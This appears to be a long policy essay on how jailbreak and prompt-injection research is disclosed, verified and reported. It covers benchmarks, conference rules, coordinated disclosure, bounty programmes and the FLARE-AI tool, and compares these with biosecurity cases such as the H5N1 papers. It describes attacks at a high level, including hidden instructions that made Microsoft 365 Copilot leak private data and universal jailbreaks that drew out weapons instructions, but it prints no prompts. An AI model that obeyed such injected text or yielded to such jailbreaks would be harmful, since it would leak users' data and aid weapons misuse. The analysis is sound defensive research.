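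Publishing individual prompts can reveal facts that an average conceals. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) plans to release its attack prompts word for word. In one test, it tried 50 prompts on GPT-4o mini and classed the model as resistant because the average success rate was only 2.0%. But one of those prompts worked in all 20 attempts, which accounts for the entire average, since one prompt in 50 is 2%. An attacker who found that prompt would not consider the model resistant. The paper could have shown this by printing each prompt's success rate and withholding the wording.

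Others release their testing software but withhold the attacks. Shaw published the corrected prompt-injection harness and its analysis scripts, but is withholding the full attack suites and the per-scenario results until the final version of the paper appears. Until then, other researchers can use the harness to test their own attacks, but they can't recalculate Shaw's figures. The paper describes most of the analyses as recomputable from the saved records, but those records are part of the withheld material.

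Time limits are easier to justify when a company can fix the flaw. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reported weaknesses in systems that let AI agents make purchases. Louck released the benchmark and a proposed defense with the paper in July, but held back the working attack code and the exact locations of the flaws under coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the affected companies first and publish later. Louck set full release for 4 October 2026, so readers who doubted the results in July knew when they could expect the missing evidence.

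*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) also ties its release to repairs, but gives no date. Its authors posted the paper while they were still notifying the affected companies. They reported only overall success rates and withheld the dataset, the program that generates attacks and all details of particular products. They intend to share the generator and a detection tool with vetted researchers who ask, but only after every company has had time to respond, so one slow company could delay even this limited release.

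Authors can also share sensitive material with reviewers without making it public. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) follows the CCS format, with code in an anonymous repository and encrypted results that reviewers can open with a password. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) divides its artifacts into a public set, with sanitised prompts and scoring rules, and a restricted set with complete transcripts. Its authors share the restricted set confidentially with peer-review venues and with affected companies, which can use it to test their fixes. Unlike a promise to share on request, both arrangements give reviewers material to run or inspect, though neither guarantees that they will run it.

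### JailbreakBench and the case for open prompts

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built the collection in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark, from open attack artifacts. They complained that many jailbreak results were impossible to reproduce because authors withheld their prompts, kept their code closed or tested hosted models that later changed. Researchers who wanted to add an attack had to submit the jailbreak prompts. The public archive stores each prompt with the model's reply, the judge's verdict and the settings.

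Having the prompts let Chao and colleagues compare attacks under the same conditions. One established attack succeeded on 3% of requests to Llama 2, somewhat less than earlier papers had reported. Chao and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. The organisers also reserved the right to read submitted replies by hand and flag entries the judge had wrongly counted as successes. Outsiders can do the same because the replies are public.

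Publishing a prompt does not always make its results replicable. One popular handwritten jailbreak succeeded on 90% of requests to an open-weight model but on none to two GPT models, probably because OpenAI had blocked it. Anyone can confirm that the prompt no longer works on the GPT models, but this does not directly show how well it worked before.

Chao's team gave three reasons for accepting the risk. Code for most jailbreak attacks was already public, so withholding the prompts would not deprive attackers of much. Most of the information requested in the tests was available through search engines. And developers could make their models more resistant by training them on the published jailbreaks. The team sent the material to leading AI companies before publishing it.

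The argument about search engines depends on models adding little to what a person could find alone, so it was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The argument about training is more durable, but Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret to prevent the tuning that Chao's team welcomes. Both teams can be right, because training on public jailbreaks may make a model somewhat safer against similar attacks even if its score on the public set exaggerates the improvement.

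A benchmark can allow such training and still protect its scores by keeping some of its prompts private. MLCommons does this in AILuminate, its general safety test, which splits more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language between a public practice set and a private official set. Researchers can check the public prompts for errors, and the organisers can use the private ones to detect models that have only learned the public set. A jailbreak benchmark could likewise publish the attacks that are old or mild enough to release and keep the rest private, though outsiders would have to trust that the private attacks were of similar quality.

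### Can a venue accept an attack that nobody else has run?

Under the 2026 rules, an author could get a paper through USENIX, S&P, CCS or NeurIPS without an outsider trying the attack. USENIX reviewers can accept an author's reason for withholding an attack without testing the attack itself. The compulsory check then covers only the artifacts that the author agreed to provide, and the tests of whether the code works and gives the reported results are optional. S&P makes the whole evaluation optional, CCS asks for a written justification, and NeurIPS does not require code.

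A USENIX committee can award the Available badge without running the code, so even a paper with public code may appear before anyone has tested it. Sceptical readers can then download the code and test it themselves. If the attack is secret, the committee's optional check may be the only chance for an outsider to run it, and the author can decline that check.

USENIX already has most of what it needs to close this gap. Its evaluators agree to keep artifacts confidential and delete them afterwards, and its rules expressly allow exploits under embargo. The organisers could require anyone who withholds an attack on safety grounds to submit it for the Reproduced badge. At least two people outside the author team would have to run the attack and get roughly the reported result before the paper earned the badge. That would catch invented results, code that doesn't run and many mistakes in copying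 figures into the paper.

A rerun would catch fewer of the errors that most often distort jailbreak results, because it inherits any faults in the authors' test requests and judge. To catch those errors, a committee would also have to read a random sample of the model's replies and check that plain requests got as many tries as the attack, which takes more time and some knowledge of the subject. S&P's limit of one day per experiment is also tight for attacks that search for a working prompt by trial and error. Chao and colleagues recorded an average of 256,000 queries for one such method. A committee could test the finished prompts much faster, but it would not learn whether the method reliably finds them.

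Hosted models create a conflict between the ethics rules and the reproducibility check. USENIX expects researchers to report vulnerabilities to the responsible company as soon as they find them, normally before submitting the paper. For the second 2026 cycle, papers were due on 5 February and artifacts for the optional check on 18 June. A company told before submission would have had more than four months to block the attack before evaluators tried it, so the attack might fail because researchers had reported it. Evaluators could instead rely on the model's saved replies, or run the attack during the original review, when the vulnerable model is more likely to be available.

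Confidential review also means that more people see the attack. USENIX tells evaluators not to keep copies, but they could still remember a short prompt. IEEE S&P's 2026 committee has dozens of members, mostly at universities but some at Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so organisers would need to keep sensitive attacks away from the affected company's competitors. S&P's preference for public research computers may also be unsuitable, because the attack would pass through systems that neither the authors nor the committee controls. These risks are small for a prompt injection that makes a test assistant forward a dummy email. However, specialists with secure facilities may be better suited than two ordinary volunteers to check a universal jailbreak that yields weapons instructions.

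Readers would know from the badge that the committee had obtained the main results, but they couldn't examine the evidence, repeat the test after a model changed or find errors the committee had missed. A short public report would make the badge more informative by stating which model version the evaluators tested, how many requests they ran and whether they read the replies themselves.

A committee can check only the papers submitted to it. USENIX lets authors post preprints during review, and attack papers often circulate as preprints before any venue has accepted them. Independent researchers produced *ADVERSA* and Shaw's audit and posted their results online. When a preprint withholds its attack, a conference rule offers no protection until the author submits the paper.

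## How well does coordinated vulnerability disclosure fit jailbreaks and prompt injection?

One outsider, the company whose product an attack breaks, can usually test it before the paper reaches a conference. Security researchers usually tell that company first and publish later, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which was developed for ordinary software. The practice suits prompt injection into a particular product fairly well, but often not jailbreaks.

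### How disclosure works for software

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, people who found software flaws shared them through email chains and online magazines such as Bugtraq, according to Hall and colleagues. Some practised "full disclosure", publishing everything at once. That warned users but also alerted attackers before anyone had a fix. Coordinated disclosure was a compromise between researchers who wanted to publish and vendors who often preferred silence.

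A case now usually starts when a researcher privately sends the vendor a report and a proof of concept, a small demonstration that triggers the flaw. During triage, the vendor's staff reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and decide who should fix it. Both sides keep the flaw secret under an embargo while engineers write the fix. The vendor then releases the fix with a public advisory that names the affected versions and credits the researcher. Many flaws also receive a severity score from 0 to 10 and an identifying number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme.

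If a flaw affects several vendors, or a vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can go to a coordinator. The best known is CERT/CC, the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988 it has received reports, coordinated fixes among affected vendors and published advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) stress in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely under this system.

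The embargo normally has a time limit, commonly 90 days. A vendor may be tempted to delay a repair because it pays for the work immediately, while its users suffer most of the harm from delay. A fixed publication date means that waiting also harms the vendor, because customers will learn that it knew about the flaw and left it open. This pressure works only if the researcher is free to publish when the embargo ends.

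Some of these limits are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its 90-day deadline for publishing to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, and will publish sooner if a patch appears first. A vendor that is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If a vendor hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and still publish on schedule. It generally holds back full technical details for 30 days after a patch to give users time to install it.

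Vendors will have less time just as AI tools increase the number of reports they receive. Participants in a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026) described heavier workloads in triaging reports, fixing vulnerabilities and assigning CVE numbers.

Disclosure also produces evidence that the flaw was real. The vendor has to reproduce the flaw before repairing it, which independently confirms the report. After publication, anyone with a copy of the old version can watch the attack work, then install the new version and watch the attack fail. Vendors also value this evidence. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), OpenAI says a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate a bug and see when an attacker could exploit it, and the company now pays more for high-quality reports.

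### Where AI attacks differ from software flaws

It is usually clear who is responsible for fixing a software flaw. If a prompt injection makes an email assistant forward private messages, the company that sells the assistant is the obvious one to tell, even if another company supplies the underlying model. But if a jailbreak works on models from five companies, each company can repair only its own model, and none can repair open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

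A fix is also less definite. A developer can train its model to refuse a known jailbreak or teach a filter to recognise it, but a reworded version may still get through. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Closing one of several hundred would hardly hinder an attacker. With a prompt injection, the vendor may be able to prevent the harm without changing the model, for example by making the assistant ask the user before it sends anything. A tester can then check whether the private data still leaks.

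A vendor may not fix a flaw even when a fix is possible. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison reviewed a series of prompt-injection flaws that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. Vendors had fixed some, but Willison was alarmed by how many remained unfixed.

A CVE number works best when the software has numbered versions. Louck's study of a platform for AI agents led to CVE-2026-30970, an ordinary software flaw that the platform's developers fixed in version 1.1.0. Louck later reported eleven further problems in version 1.3.0 and could state that ten of them remained in version 1.4.0. Researchers cannot be this exact about a jailbreak of a hosted model that changes without a new name. It is also unclear how much someone can reword a jailbreak before it needs its own CVE number.

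Severity scores for software measure what an attacker can do to a computer system, such as read its data or take control of it. The harm from a jailbreak depends on what the model's answer lets a person do outside that system, and on what that person could already do without the model. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, but the industry has not agreed on one for jailbreaks in general.

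### Two disclosures from 2025

A prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, fit coordinated disclosure well. Aim Labs, a security research group, told Microsoft in January 2025 that hidden instructions could make the assistant leak a company's private data. Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical and repaired it on its own servers in May. Aim Labs published its account in June, and Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. The embargo lasted about five months, well over the usual 90 days, but a single company was responsible for the flaw, which could be repaired and given a CVE number like other software flaws.

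Microsoft's fix gave outsiders less evidence than an ordinary software patch would, because Microsoft changed its own servers and nobody else could go back to the vulnerable version to repeat the attack. Microsoft's confirmation was still strong evidence, since a company has little reason to admit to a critical flaw that doesn't exist.

CERT/CC had more trouble with two jailbreaks that each worked on several companies' models. It told five vendors about them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 6 March 2025. It told Meta on 18 March and X, which then offered the Grok models, on 8 April. On 25 April it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which credits both reporters. The first five vendors had 50 days' notice and X had 17.

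The advisory is hard to interpret because its vendor-by-vendor record does not match the rest of the text. The advisory says that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but the record contains only one statement, from DeepSeek, and CERT/CC recorded that it had received none from the other six. The main text also lists DeepSeek among the companies affected by the first jailbreak, while the record lists it as "Not Affected". DeepSeek's statement partly explains this difference, because the company accepted that the report described a "traditional jailbreak attack" but did not regard this as a vulnerability in the system's architecture.

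CERT/CC gave the two jailbreaks one of its own reference numbers, but the advisory lists no CVE numbers. It also omits model versions, success rates and the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell how reliably the jailbreaks worked or which company stopped them. CERT/CC called them "of low severity on their own", although it listed instructions for weapons and malware among the possible results.

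0DIN, a specialist intermediary that Mozilla founded in 2024 to pay researchers for flaws in generative AI, recorded slightly more. Its entry for another jailbreak, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Scientific Escalation" Tactic* (2025), gives a disclosure date of 13 March 2025, a publication date of 14 July and the names of three vulnerable models. 0DIN rated the jailbreak low in severity and filed it under "Prompt Injection", so someone searching its records for one kind of attack could easily retrieve the other.

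### Who accepts jailbreak reports in 2026

An August 2026 review by Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The terms below come from that review, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and cyber safeguards post, and OpenAI's programme announcement (2026).

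| Programme | What it accepts | What researchers may publish | Who judges the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks that get answers to a set of harmful biology questions; pays up to $35,000 | Nothing about a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Anthropic, with an internal rubric |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5; unpaid | Their findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Anthropic |
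| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge; pays up to $50,000 | No prompts, outputs, findings or correspondence without OpenAI's consent | OpenAI, with a rubric researchers can't see |

Researchers must apply to join either biology programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies specify biology on their own pages, so a researcher with a jailbreak that works only for chemical weapons may have nowhere to submit it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, however, describe the programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

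The cybersecurity programme is much closer to traditional disclosure. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement and can also tell other affected companies. Anthropic set it up after the US government suspended Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to that pressure. They want Anthropic to offer the same terms for biology.

Their claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak is a little too strong. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form for submitting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, though Anthropic made no promise there about replies, grading or publication.

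Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 reporting systems, found that Google's exclusion covers only one of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines. Google accepts the other three in its vulnerability programme and sends the excluded kind, which covers content violations, to separate channels.

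The changes that followed the August review did little for people with jailbreaks to report. OpenAI raised its rewards for software vulnerabilities in the autumn, to as much as $172,000 with bonuses, but Pogorelec's report doesn't mention jailbreaks. Anthropic's shorter deadlines don't cover them, and Google appears to have kept its exclusion. Outside these companies, the AI security firm Gray Swan relaunched a contest in October with $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading models, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

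### Why developers restrict reports and publication

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This reasoning has some merit, since better training or filters could do more good than closing hundreds of jailbreaks one at a time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. That would make individual reports valuable even if a lasting fix takes years.

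Google relies instead on feedback tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can mark a response as unsafe but receives no acknowledgement. A separate form for unlawful content warns that a report doesn't guarantee action. Neither has a place to describe a method that works across many requests. Google's argument about slow repairs may justify refusing to pay for jailbreaks or promise a date for a fix, but it doesn't explain why a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak can't send a full description and get a reply.

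OpenAI has a more practical reason for limiting what it accepts. Millions of people can produce a rude reply, so without a limit the staff who assess reports would have little time for dangerous ones. OpenAI's general safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* notes that the company runs separate private campaigns for particular harms. OpenAI may still reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". But the remediation requirement favours flaws that resemble software bugs, and a serious jailbreak may have no discrete fix.

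Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for secrecy before a fix, but object to confidentiality agreements that continue afterwards. Anthropic's biology bounty requires participants to keep even "resolved" jailbreaks confidential, although Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely. By contrast, when Anthropic finds software flaws, it keeps the right to publish them after 30 or 45 days.

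A biology jailbreak differs from a software vulnerability because the public can't install a patch against it, and it may still work on another company's model. These differences are a good reason to keep the prompt secret permanently, but a much weaker reason to forbid a researcher from saying that the jailbreak existed, how often it worked and how long the repair took. A researcher under that ban also can't use a publication date to press for a repair.

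The agreements may keep other companies from fixing the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone who submits a jailbreak to one bounty may warn other companies whose models it also breaks. Anthropic is clearer about ordinary software flaws. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it asks researchers to notify each organisation separately when a flaw affects several AI services.

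Companies also have a conflict of interest when they grade severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Even Gleave, whose organisation tests models for many developers before release, reports that developers dispute severity and set repair schedules on their own. Developers may also have a legal motive for silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could later help people sue the developer. They don't show that any company ignored a report for that reason, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the cause was legal caution or an understaffed safety team.

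### Barton-Cooper's disclosure

Barton-Cooper had tried to report a jailbreak himself. By his account, he discovered in September 2025 that he could adapt part of a research tool he had planned to release as open source into a universal jailbreak. Within days he had confirmed that it worked on three of four leading models. He began contacting the affected companies that month, through official channels where he could find them and informal ones elsewhere.

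He describes SpaceXAI's reply in the most detail. The company's bounty rules directed reports about model behaviour to a safety email address. In October 2025 he wrote to that address with screenshots of several dangerous responses, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

He reports that some developers fixed the problem, while others kept releasing new models that were still vulnerable. He later tested 23 models from seven companies, with 179 harmful requests in each run. Recent Anthropic models gave no successful answers. Newer Google models resisted better than older ones but still produced some. The Grok models had also become much more resistant since the previous autumn, but he could not confirm whether SpaceXAI had acted on his email or had improved its safeguards generally. A software advisory would normally have settled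 that by linking the report to a particular fix.

When he published his results in 2026, he withheld the prompt and any precise description of its parts. He described the test set, the judge and the settings, and gave the success rate for each model. He also reported how often each model answered the plain requests, a baseline that many papers omit. Affected developers and government AI safety institutes can ask for the full version. He published this much because every technique involved was already in the literature and because he thought the public should know that such attacks still worked. He was unsure how much detail was safe, and no coordinator existed to help him decide.

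His results have more support than many published rates. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read some of the Gemini and Grok responses and judged that they contained actionable detail on high-risk subjects, though some instructions were incomplete or scientifically wrong. One automated judge still did most of the scoring. Outsiders can't rerun the test without the prompt, which the companies have. If any of these companies had published a short statement giving the model version, its own test result and the date of the fix, readers would have had good evidence for the claim without seeing the attack.

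### Safe harbour, a clearinghouse and FLARE-AI

Researchers have been trying to adapt disclosure to AI for several years. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that people were reporting AI harms ad hoc, and proposed a structured process covering more than security vulnerabilities. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (March 2025) presented a proposal by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. The group asked developers to protect outside researchers and to build shared systems for reporting flaws and coordinating the response. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) compares the idea to "white-hat" hacking, in which people break into systems to help secure them.

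Researchers seeking protection most often ask for a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules. Jailbreak researchers need one because asking a model for harmful material breaks most developers' usage policies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing promises may not cover these researchers because many security programmes exclude jailbreaks.

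A safe harbour would help companies fix flaws by making people less afraid to report them. It could help verification even more, because a second team replicating a jailbreak has to send the same kind of forbidden requests as the first. At present, anyone who checks another team's result risks losing their account over a flaw the company may already know about. The safe harbour would need to cover replication explicitly, since a policy written for people who discover new flaws might not protect someone testing a known one.

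Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want narrower non-disclosure agreements. These would still cover complete prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers about the attack. Readers still couldn't reproduce the attack, but more organisations able to test it could receive it.

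They ask companies to publish their grading rubrics in enough detail for a specialist to apply them, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. A public rubric would let outsiders judge whether two companies mean the same thing by "severe" without revealing how any jailbreak works. The companies could still reasonably keep their test questions private.

In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would verify submitters' identities, grade each jailbreak on a common scale and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies simultaneously. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish and receive credit. It would also publish the number and severity of jailbreaks reported for each model, and how long they took to fix. Participating developers would pay for the bounties.

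The clearinghouse would add more to verification than any other proposal here. Outside specialists would check model outputs that appeared to meet the severity standard, which could catch the vacuous answers that automated judges often count as successes. To support a paper's success rate, the clearinghouse would also have to rerun the attack and send the same requests without the jailbreak an equal number of times, but the proposal includes neither step. Repair times would be hard to define, because a fix may cut a jailbreak's success rate from 90% to 5% without eliminating it. A central collection of working jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for theft.

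FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool, supplies one part of such a system. It lets a person send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Researchers from MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and other institutions released it on 1 July 2026. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

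Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI after consulting 49 experts and comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name or left further details to an open text box, but developers told the team that they also need to know the version and whether the person used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those relevant to the case.

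Better reporting forms would make later checks easier, since a success rate means little without the model version. But even a complete form contains only the reporter's account, which someone else has to test. FLARE-AI can pass reports to CERT/CC, whose staff will review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Carnegie Mellon University expects this link between the two to allow "cross-platform examination" and says that CERT/CC can issue CVE numbers and advisories. If CERT/CC staff run the jailbreaks themselves and publish the versions and dates they tested, their advisories could be much more informative than the one from April 2025.

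When FLARE-AI launched, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. Sending one report to many places helps when many models share a flaw, but it also shows the attack to more people. The tool suggests recipients, which may include incident databases as well as developers, but the reporter makes the final choice, so someone with a working universal jailbreak for weapons instructions would still have to decide which of them should see the prompt.

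## What happened when biologists tried to withhold parts of dangerous papers?

Biologists were debating who should see dangerous results years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. In 2011, a US advisory board asked two leading journals to leave key details out of bird flu papers. In 2013, a team in California reported what it believed was a new toxin and withheld the gene sequence. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft described a weakness in the screening of DNA orders and shared its sensitive data only with approved applicants.

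### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people and often kills them, but has not spread easily between people. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a version that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

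The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects, and its expert advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), reviewed the papers that autumn. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the papers showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which nobody had known for certain and which health officials needed to know. The board also judged that the details would let other people make such a virus, so in December 2011 it recommended publishing the papers without the details that could enable misuse. According to MDedge, a medical news service, the board objected to the methods sections.

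The board could not enforce this advice. But NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports. In January 2012, flu researchers also announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, and the pause lasted about a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that they wanted to give the community time to deal with the controversy. The pause applied to new experiments and did not settle who could read about the finished ones.

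At a World Health Organization (WHO) technical meeting in February 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. Both then revised their papers. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors and reversed its position. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

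The majority thought the revised papers would not allow anyone to cause harm in the near term, because the mutations they described did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. It also thought the information could help monitor flu in animals. To the six dissenters, Fouchier's modified virus appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, which would make his paper "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, since the virus might evolve differently in nature, and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

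The 18 experts had seen the same manuscript and been able to question its author, but they disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. The board's reversal on Fouchier's paper was also conditional. The board asked for scientific clarifications before publication and said the paper should contain no additional information that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne.

The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April 2012, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes the editor of *Nature* as "delighted". *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

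The Dutch government also held that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal meant exporting sensitive technology, which required a licence under European Union rules. Fouchier argued that the rules exempted basic scientific research, but applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Science* published his paper on 22 June, about eight months after he submitted it. Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether such papers need a licence. A district court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding the question.

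### Why nobody received the withheld details

Redaction was supposed to keep the details from the public while still giving access to flu researchers and health officials who had a good reason to see them. When the NSABB met in March 2012, no system existed for sharing the details selectively. Both the majority and the minority of the board called for one, and the board urged the government to build it quickly, adding that many of the difficulties were legal.

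Export control was one of these difficulties. US export rules generally exempt research results that scientists intend to publish openly. Once the authors agreed to withhold part of a paper, that part could lose the exemption, and sending it to a foreign laboratory might require a licence. Many of the people with the best reason to see the details worked abroad, in countries where H5N1 was circulating among birds.

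Somebody would also have had to decide who had a "legitimate need to know", check applicants in dozens of countries and deal with anyone who passed the details on. The board's majority worried that other countries might resent the United States for withholding results that could protect them. International flu monitoring depends on those countries sharing information freely.

Officials were trying to solve these problems when two finished papers were already at the journals. The board concluded that institutions should identify them early in a project, and that waiting until a manuscript is ready for publication is far too late.

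The episode is weak evidence that restricted access doesn't work, although it is often cited as proof. The system failed because nobody had settled the law, the criteria or the administration in advance. It never had any approved readers, so the episode doesn't show whether they would have leaked the withheld methods.

### The botulinum toxin

The bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* makes botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Until 2013, scientists recognised seven types of the toxin, labelled A to G, and had antitoxins against all of them. That October, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, type H, from a baby with botulism. In their tests, the available antitoxins did not stop it.

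The California researchers left out the gene sequence because they feared that someone could use it to make the toxin before an antitoxin existed. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to deposit sequences in a public database, but according to CIDRAP it made an exception. The researchers had consulted several federal agencies first. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, denied that anyone had recommended withholding the sequence or placed conditions on publication, which suggests that the researchers and the journal made the choice themselves.

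In an article by the health reporter Branswell, Fouchier, whose own paper had been through a much longer dispute, asked why the authors could not wait until they had an antitoxin. The journal's deputy editor replied that other scientists needed to know about the toxin. The journal planned to publish the sequence once an antitoxin to type H existed.

That antitoxin turned out to be unnecessary. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin tested the toxin in mice and in nerve cells. They found that the antitoxin already in the government's emergency stockpile blocked it completely, and that the antitoxin's type A component was essential. They also compared the toxin's gene with known ones and found that the toxin was a hybrid of familiar types, which they classed as a variant of type A. Harvard Medical School's *Uncovering Toxin X* describes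 type H as "a false alarm".

The California team may have made no mistake in the laboratory. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, suggested that the older Defense Department antitoxin the team used might have been weaker, though she called this "just my guess". Either way, the reason for secrecy was a test result that depended on one team's materials and did not hold up when another team used different ones.

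Another laboratory could have discovered this sooner. KRCU (2014), a public radio station, reported on 18 December 2014 that the CDC had waited two years to receive the bacterial strain. The wait must have begun before the October 2013 paper, so the missing sequence cannot have caused all of it. To test whether an antitoxin works, a laboratory needs the toxin or the bacterium that makes it. The sequence matters more for deciding whether the toxin is new. Johnson (2014) challenged the claim that it was new in a letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, while the sequence was still secret and readers could not settle the matter themselves.

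Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who already knew the CDC's preliminary results, published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the original report. The CDC and Wisconsin team's full paper followed in June 2015, so for about half a year the public had the sequence but no scientific paper showing that the toxin was treatable.

Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the NSABB, drew mixed lessons in a commentary published with that paper. He praised the California researchers for acting on their own initiative and the journal for publishing the warning without the recipe. He also approved of how the strain eventually reached other laboratories, under existing federal rules that allow only registered, vetted researchers to hold dangerous agents.

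Keim objected to the delay and to the complete secrecy around the sequence. The authors could have shared it confidentially under the kind of contract laboratories already use for biological materials. Because they didn't, other scientists had to sequence the gene again. He also warned that researchers might withhold data to hold up their competitors, and called this unethical when public health was at stake. He proposed giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date by which the authors must release it.

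The department replied that it did not usually find agents of this kind, had chosen to proceed carefully, and had handed control of the strain to the federal government.

### The DNA-screening paper

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each request for genes that could produce a dangerous toxin or virus. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a team led from Microsoft (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) calls this screening a choke point, because a protein designed on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it. The team found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them.

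The researchers copied the coordinated disclosure process used for software flaws. Before publishing, they worked in confidence with DNA companies and developers of screening software, and several developers updated their products. The updated versions caught most, but not all, of the designs that seemed likely to work. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, about two years after the project began.

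The public paper reports the weakness and how much the updates helped. The sensitive data and code went to IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit based in Geneva. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by how dangerous it would be if misused. Researchers who want it must explain who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and accept conditions on its use. IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger passes. Microsoft provided money to maintain the arrangement, and *Science* accepted it in place of full public release.

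This is close to what Keim had asked for ten years earlier, and the paper had advantages that the bird flu papers lacked. The authors arranged access before publication. The defenders were a fairly small group of companies and software developers whom the authors could identify and contact. Those defenders could also fix much of the problem with a software update, which isn't possible with a new flu.

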